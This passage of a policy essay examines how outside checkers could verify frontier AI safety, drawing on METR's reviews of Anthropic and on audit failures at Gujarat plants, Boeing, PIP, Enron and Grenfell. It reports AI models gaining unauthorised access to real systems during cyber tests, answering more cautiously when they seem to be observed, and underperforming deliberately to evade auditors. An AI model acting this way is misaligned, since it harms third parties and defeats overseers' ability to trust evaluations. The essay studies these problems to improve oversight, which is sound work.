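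Secrecy is a harder problem because data centres hold trade secrets and may do military work, and an inspector with enough access to check a model might also be able to steal it. The Soviet Union long refused inspections for similar reasons, so the first arms control agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that did not require entry. AI inspections could likewise begin with satellite images and chip counts, which reveal little about how a model works. These methods would provide weaker evidence, but states could add more intrusive checks as trust grew.

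Even good inspections may not lead to action, as North Korea showed, and the US and China can each veto Security Council measures. Supporters can point to Thailand, where other countries acted without waiting for the Council. Countries could similarly refuse to buy AI services from a state that broke the rules, or to sell it chip-making equipment. But such pressure takes time, and a state with 160,000 suitable chips could expel the inspectors and train a model like Larch in about nine days. Other countries would therefore have to agree on their response in advance.

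Treaties are also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. Governments moved faster after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and it took effect in October. They acted quickly because a disaster had already happened, and waiting for one would be too late to prevent irreversible AI harm. But they also chose a narrow duty that was easy to accept, and an agreement to report serious AI incidents could be equally narrow.

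Negotiators can also keep technical details out of the main treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure, because a limit on computing power could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

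## Whether outsiders can judge a developer's evidence

Regulators, auditors and international inspectors would all have to judge evidence that a developer produced about its own model. The main views on who should prevent irreversible harm differ first on whether outsiders can do this. People who favour developer responsibility stress how little outsiders know about a model, while the other views depend on outsiders knowing enough to judge the evidence. If only a developer's engineers can understand its safety case, an auditor who approves it is just repeating their opinion.

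An outsider may never see the important evidence, or may see it and not understand it. A law that gives outsiders access can solve only the first problem.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, works much like a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably stop other misalignment from causing a catastrophe, including an irreversible one that starts inside the company. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it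 believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of the review's conclusions.

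METR's best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

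METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of one, so reviewers who are sure it isn't capable don't need to assess its aims or safeguards. Suppose reviewers are confident that the chance of Larch being capable of causing a catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if they know nothing about Larch's aims or the developer's monitoring. If the chance is 1 in 2 for Larch's successor and they still know nothing about its aims or the monitoring, they can't rule out an overall risk of 1 in 2.

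METR's reason for agreeing will therefore stop applying as models improve. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

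These reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's argument, and why a checker should report separately on the level of risk and the quality of the evidence. In the October review, METR's criticism was more useful than its agreement with Anthropic, and a summary that mentioned only the agreement would leave it out. METR could only publish its criticism, whereas a British offshore regulator can reject a weak safety case even if it suspects that the platform is safe.

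### What each kind of access allows

Suppose a checker wants to know whether Larch is safe enough for its developer to use internally.

| Access | What the checker can learn | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | How Larch behaves with its safeguards on | What Larch could do without them, or how unreleased versions behave |
| Model without safeguards | What Larch could do for a thief or for someone who gets past the safeguards | Whether the safeguards work, or whether Larch is hiding abilities |
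| Internal documents | Whether the developer's reasoning holds, and whether the public version is fair | Whether the documents leave something out |
| Staff | How the company applies its rules in practice, and what its engineers doubt | What staff do not know or will not say |
| Training records | What Larch has done, and what its training rewarded | Misbehaviour that leaves no visible trace |

Records matter most for rare behaviour. If Larch tampers with its monitoring in one internal task out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The records of 100,000 past tasks would contain about ten cases, though the checker would still have to recognise them.

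Developers can miss such cases too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Preparing records for an outsider helped it find a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

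The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model METR had reviewed in March. It occurred during testing, not public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote. But it weakens any argument that relies on the absence of known incidents, because nobody had yet checked where this one would have been found.

METR has since had much wider access. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With this access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated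 the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Government testers and voluntary access

On 3 December 2026, in the parliamentary exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the British government said that its AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", but this does not include every such model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Anthropic had previously given the institute early access to Mythos, so a developer's past cooperation does not reliably predict what it will do next.

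When the UK institute does get access to a model, it can find things that it could not find by reading documents. In one evaluation, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. A tester that runs a dangerous model takes on some of the duty to operate it safely and, like a developer, can fail in that duty.

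CAISI, the US federal testing centre, has also found faults that a developer had missed. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another weakness could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That year CAISI also tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing the company's help, because it could download the weights. When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer decides which version either institute tests, for how long and with which safeguards off.

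### Enough people and good enough methods

State governments have less evidence to judge. California's officials can use the documents that SB 53 requires to check whether a company has published what it must, and whether its account fits the incidents it reports. They cannot confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability unless somebody tests it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, but the best evidence about that is inside the companies.

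Governments and developers compete for experts, as the careers of the Carnegie report's contributors show. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team, and needs access to people more than to documents (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Matching every role may be necessary for a full audit, but METR found important weaknesses with far fewer people, in an eleven-week study that took about 27 person-weeks. Similar studies of three kinds of risk at each of six developers would take about 500 person-weeks, or ten to eleven people working for a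 year. Repeating them every quarter would take a little over 40 people. That is a small number for an industry of this size, though few people have the necessary skills.

Better staffing would not fix the testing methods. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes identified the person in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are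 becoming harder to oversee.

The developer faces these problems too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations and reports that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The developer sees more of the evidence than outsiders do, but its advantage in understanding that evidence is smaller than those who would leave the judgement to developers suggest.

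### How much developers should keep secret

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Every outside checker is also another target for thieves. According to METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026), attackers stole a key in March that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, METR saw attackers try and fail to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. But if it had stored a copy of Larch's weights, a mistake like that could have caused an irreversible loss.

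However, a checker does not need its own copy of sensitive material. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026, in Japanese) reports in Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the team has six members, works on company hardware in company offices, and can publish its risk analysis without an Anthropic veto. This removes much of the security objection because the most sensitive material can stay with the developer.

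Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because they limit what the checker can tell anyone else. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals would have less time to make their models safe. Redactions removed less from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

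Even a small redaction can change the impression a report gives. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Both versions may be accurate, but only a reader of the private one would know how close the estimate was to 2.

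British MPs on the Commons business committee have asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons for not publishing something do not justify keeping it from Parliament (Byrne, 2026).

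Byrne has the stronger argument, provided that the committee can keep the material secure and find experts to read it. Confidential disclosure would let somebody check METR's work without revealing the material to Anthropic's competitors. It would not satisfy Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standard claims about safety and there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk. Researchers can develop such methods only if many of them can see the evidence and criticise one another's readings of it. A few people with confidential access can check whether a developer followed a known method, but they are less likely to discover that the method is wrong.

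### Testing the auditors

Experiments could settle much of this dispute by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute and partners ran a harder contest in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately. The opposing team could not reliably tell these from the other models, even with access to their inner workings.

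A test of audits would have to copy the conditions auditors work under. Larch's developer could prepare 20 versions of the model, ten of them with a planted fault, and give each audit team the same few weeks but a different level of access. A team that guessed would have about a 2% chance of judging 15 or more versions correctly. The developer's safety staff should take the same test without being told about the faults. The test should also include errors planted in the safety case, such as a missing set of transcripts, because METR had only a document to review in October.

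Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding them would not prove that an auditor can catch everything. Missing them would be more informative. If teams with only documents missed most of the faults and teams with training records found them, legislators would know to require access to training records. If the developer's own staff did no better than outsiders, developers could no longer claim that only they can judge the evidence. If both staff and outsiders failed, nobody could rely on a safety case that depended on detecting such faults.

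## Whether checking by paid or delegated parties can be trusted

An auditor who can find a flaw in Larch must also be willing to report it, but most proposals would have the auditor work for the company it reports on. Supporters of private auditing think good rules can keep a paid checker honest, while supporters of public control doubt it. AI audits are too new to show who is right, but other industries have relied on paid or delegated checkers for decades.

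### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants that might pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. For each audit, a private auditor visited the plant three times, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

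The rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

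The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
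4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from using better firms.

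Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large breaches. Those penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

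Because the four changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The researchers also think the changes depended on each other, since repeat checks give a weak incentive if a plant can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, yet almost three in ten readings were false. A register of approved AI auditors, such as California's, is therefore unlikely to be enough to make audits trustworthy.

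Repeat checks could work for part of an AI audit. Suppose Larch's auditor reports 40 test results and has made up five of them. If a second team repeats eight of the tests, chosen at random, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one with a made-up result. But the second team needs something it can measure again, as the engineers in Gujarat had. No settled method exists for measuring whether Larch is hiding an ability, so a second team might learn no more than the first.

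### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the checker can be an employee of the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some companies to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing designed its aircraft and wrote the safety assessments, and a unit of Boeing employees then checked much of this work for the FAA. The FAA checked the rest and supervised the unit.

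Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

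The FAA divided the certification of the Boeing 737 Max into 93 plans. At first it delegated 35 of them to Boeing and kept certification of the flight controls for itself. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

That same year Boeing changed MCAS so that the software could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee's staff concluded that Boeing had not classed the software as safety-critical because it wanted to avoid closer scrutiny and extra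 pilot training, Good Morning America reports. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA officials who decide how much training pilots need.

The watchdog also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make the delegated staff independent enough. Congress tried to fix this in December 2020 with a law that, according to Elias (2021) in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, banned undue pressure on delegated staff and required manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems. The law also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to make full use of delegation. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must now approve each member of a delegated unit itself and appoint safety advisers to work with them.

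The law did not end the pressure on delegated workers. In 2025 the FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a delegated worker to sign off on a 737 MAX, ArcaMax reports.

### The defence of delegation

The FAA denies ever letting companies certify themselves, and argues that delegation puts more experts to work on each aircraft. Five specialists whom the transport secretary appointed after the crashes largely agreed. In their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), they called the certification system effective and warned against dismantling it. From 2013 to 2017 the FAA issued more than 10,000 approvals for parts and 4,000 for changes to existing designs. It would need many more engineers to do all this alone, and would have to compete with manufacturers to hire them,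 just as governments compete with AI developers for staff.

Delegation also has a long safety record. The committee notes that the fatality rate on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. This comparison slightly overstates the case for delegation, because two crashes killed 340 people in the first of those years and the second figure excludes the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Technology, training and procedures also improved. Still, flying could hardly have become so safe if delegated checks were generally worthless.

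The record is weaker evidence about new technology, which the FAA's guidance did not handle well, according to the department's watchdog. The specialists concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process for the MAX. The House investigators accepted that the aircraft might have complied with the rules, but thought this proved that the rules were inadequate. The investigators have the better argument, because certification is meant to keep unsafe aircraft out of the air. Illinois's AI audits, which also test compliance rather than safety, could fail in the same way.

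Delegation works best when the regulator can compare its own results with the delegate's. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the airworthiness certificate each new MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months their findings were comparable, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates again, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

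Airways points out that this power covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs. A factory produces hundreds of nearly identical aircraft, so the FAA could compare many results. New aircraft designs and new frontier models are much rarer, so there would be fewer results to compare.

### PIP breast implants

In the EU, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices. Governments approve these certifiers, but manufacturers choose and pay them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit the quality system behind its breast implants. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The scandal affected about 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*.

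TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it with false documents, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. But TÜV was easy to deceive, because its staff visited the factory eight times in ten years and never examined the implants or the company's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV because PIP was insolvent by then. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

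The EU's Court of Justice ruled on Elisabeth Schmitt's case in 2017. It held that the certifier's role is to protect patients, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. But the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to act only when it had evidence that a device might break the rules, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. Without those checks, a certifier is unlikely to find such evidence.

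The Court of Justice left national courts to decide whether TÜV owed the women compensation, and they disagreed. In January 2017, a court in Toulon, France, ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June. In an earlier French case, an appeal court had cleared the company, but the country's highest court overturned that judgment in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. That ruling came eleven years after the fraud was discovered, so liability was a slow way to make certifiers careful.

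Legislators also changed the certifier's duties. A 2017 regulation, which took full effect for medical devices in 2021, required certifiers to visit manufacturers at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. National and EU experts now jointly assess certifiers before approving them. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier. The stricter rules also left too few approved certifiers to handle the work, so in 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028 to avoid device shortages.

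### Enron and the overseer of auditors

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its managers prepared the accounts, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited them. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

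The partners who handle a client can have different interests from their audit firm. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm, but the Houston partners who handled Enron stood to lose their most important client. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of private auditing, that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client.

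Accountants at that time mostly checked each other. Deloitte, a rival firm, reviewed Andersen's quality controls and approved them weeks after Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress gave the task to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects them and can fine or ban them. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, as it does FINRA. The 2002 law also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it had independent directors hire the auditor instead of managers, though the company still pays. Three former heads of the SEC wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

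Each year, PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits for serious deficiencies, meaning cases where the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The results for the four largest firms have varied a lot.

| Year of inspection | Inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, Flook reports. Among auditors of brokerage firms the rate was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, and the PCAOB (2026) stresses that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these deficiencies occurred even though the auditors had detailed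 standards and knew that inspectors might reopen their files, and AI auditors have neither such standards nor such inspections.

The fall to 8% could mean better audits or softer inspections. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, credits the firms with meaningful progress. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. He also notes that under President Trump the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer admits that he is speculating, and outsiders cannot check because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. An overseer of AI auditors would need some protection from political pressure, and would need to publish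 enough for others to judge whether it had become lenient.

### When a second check adds little

An honest auditor can still add little if it makes the same mistakes as the developer. The chance that both miss a flaw is the chance that the developer misses it, multiplied by the chance that the auditor misses it given that the developer did. Suppose Larch's developer and auditor each miss 10% of flaws, and their mistakes are independent. Then 1% of flaws get past both. If the auditor reuses the developer's tests, it may miss 60% of the flaws the developer missed, in which case 6% of all flaws get past both.

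If a developer missed 100 of 1,000 flaws, an independent auditor would leave ten of those undetected, while an expert auditor who reused the developer's tests would leave 60. A weaker auditor with its own tests could do better than that expert. If it missed 30% of flaws, independently of which ones the developer missed, 30 of the 100 would remain.

TÜV relied on documents that PIP had prepared, and something similar happened with the 737 MAX. Boeing and the FAA both assumed that a fault in MCAS would look to pilots like a familiar problem with the tail controls, for which they had a checklist. The FAA's test pilots had flown with MCAS, but the rules did not require anyone to test it for combinations of mechanical failure and human error.

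Developers and auditors increasingly use language models as checkers, which may make checkers' mistakes more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These results come partly from older models, but the trend suggests that newer models' errors could be even more alike.

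Reading a model's internal signals does not necessarily solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims. In their written answers, both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. With probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity, the figure was 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were slightly more correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for written answers). If two checkers each missed 10% of flaws and their misses had a correlation of 0.25, both would miss about 3.3% of flaws, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

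An auditor of Larch should therefore write some tests without seeing the developer's, and should not rely on Larch or a closely related model to grade the results.

### Which AI audit schemes could work

It is a warning sign when a company pays the party that checks it, but who chooses and can replace the checker seems to matter more. Listed companies pay their own auditors, and that system works tolerably well when a public body reviews some of the audits. The checker also needs evidence that the company did not prepare, and a regulator must be ready to act on a bad report. The main AI schemes differ widely in how far they meet these conditions.

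| Scheme | Developer cannot choose the checker | Someone else rechecks the work | Checker can run its own tests | State can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | No | No | Not guaranteed | Only if the developer broke its legal duties or its own framework |
| White House accord | No | No | Not specified | No new power |
| Licensed private regulators | No | Government reviews results | Yes | Can withdraw the private regulator's licence |
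| Industry body under federal supervision | Yes | Government can | Yes | Depends on the law that creates it |
| EU evaluations | Yes | Not routinely | Yes | Yes |

The EU's evaluations come closest, though they are optional. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch would have no public supervisor, so it would be more like the accounting profession before the Enron scandal, when accountants largely regulated themselves.

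Illinois could improve its audits without creating a large new agency. The state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all large developers pay into, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. Auditors might still go easy on a company that could later hire them for other work, because there are so few developers. The state would therefore also need to restrict such work.

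If a model could cause irreversible harm, the second team must finish its repeat tests before the model is released or put to risky internal use. In Gujarat, the repeat tests could come later because an inspector who caught a false reading could still make the plant clean up. Under Illinois's yearly audit schedule, a model released a month after one audit could be in use for eleven months before the next.

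## Where responsibility is lost between actors

An honest and capable auditor offers no protection against a danger it expects somebody else to check for. The main views on preventing irreversible harm therefore differ on whether adding actors increases or reduces protection. Supporters of dividing duties along the supply chain tend to see each extra party as another chance to catch a mistake. Supporters of prime responsibility worry that each party will leave the work to the others, and Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about shared responsibility.

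Responsibility tends to be lost in recurring ways. Sometimes nobody classifies the danger, or each actor relies on another's check. Information may also not pass from one organisation to another. After the harm, the person nearest to it may be blamed while nothing else changes.

### Who relied on whom at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The final report of the public inquiry, published in September 2024, blamed decades of government failure, a careless construction industry and dishonest manufacturers, according to Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry*.

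The fire spread mainly through panels that builders had added during a refurbishment. Each had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Many organisations could have kept these panels off the tower.

| Actor | Its task | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic, maker of the panels | Disclose how the panels burned | Concealed tests in which the type later used at Grenfell did very badly |
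| British Board of Agrément, certifier | Check the maker's claims | Relied on Arconic for information and issued a misleading certificate |
| Building Research Establishment, test laboratory | Test the wall insulation | Left out of its report the fire-resistant boards that had helped the insulation pass |
| Studio E, architect | Design a wall that met the regulations | Relied on the cladding contractor and the fire engineer |
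| Exova, fire engineer | Assess the fire safety of the refurbishment | Left the outer wall for a later report, which it never wrote |
| Rydon and Harley, main contractor and cladding contractor | Build a safe wall | Relied on the designers, on each other and on building control |
| Kensington and Chelsea council, building control | Check the plans and the work | Approved the work without establishing that the wall complied |

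In 2013, Exova reported that the Grenfell Tower refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside of the building, but added that a future version of its report would confirm this. Nobody on the project insisted on seeing that version. The inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, described the companies' accounts of who was responsible as a "merry-go-round of buck-passing".

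The government also failed to classify the danger. Its guidance accepted panels rated "Class 0", which describes how fire spreads across a panel's surface and reveals little about its core. In 2001, a test for the government showed how violently panels with a polyethylene core could burn, but officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance.

Some manufacturers deliberately misled their customers, so lost responsibility was not the only cause. But the deception worked partly because each organisation treated the previous one's certificate or approval as proof that the wall was safe.

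### Why nobody may act

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a similar problem mathematically and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several companies notice that nobody has tested the hypothetical model Larch with access to payment tools. Any one of them could prevent a disaster by paying for a test. The test costs c = $2 million, and each company would lose b = $10 million if nobody ran it. Each would rather pay for the test than suffer the disaster, but would prefer that another company pay.

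If the n companies are alike and have not agreed who should act, each one acts with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally good for it. Let q be the chance that a given company waits. A company that acts gets b − c. One that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets b(1 − q^(n−1)). The two are equal when q^(n−1) = c/b, so the chance that all n companies wait is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

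| Number of companies | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding companies makes the outcome worse here because each one becomes less willing to act. As their number grows, the chance that none of them acts approaches 20%.

Real people seem to do better than the model predicts. In experiments published in 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the model. In another respect the model's predictions are too optimistic, because they assume that everyone knows about the danger. Most of the companies at Grenfell did not realise that the wall needed another check.

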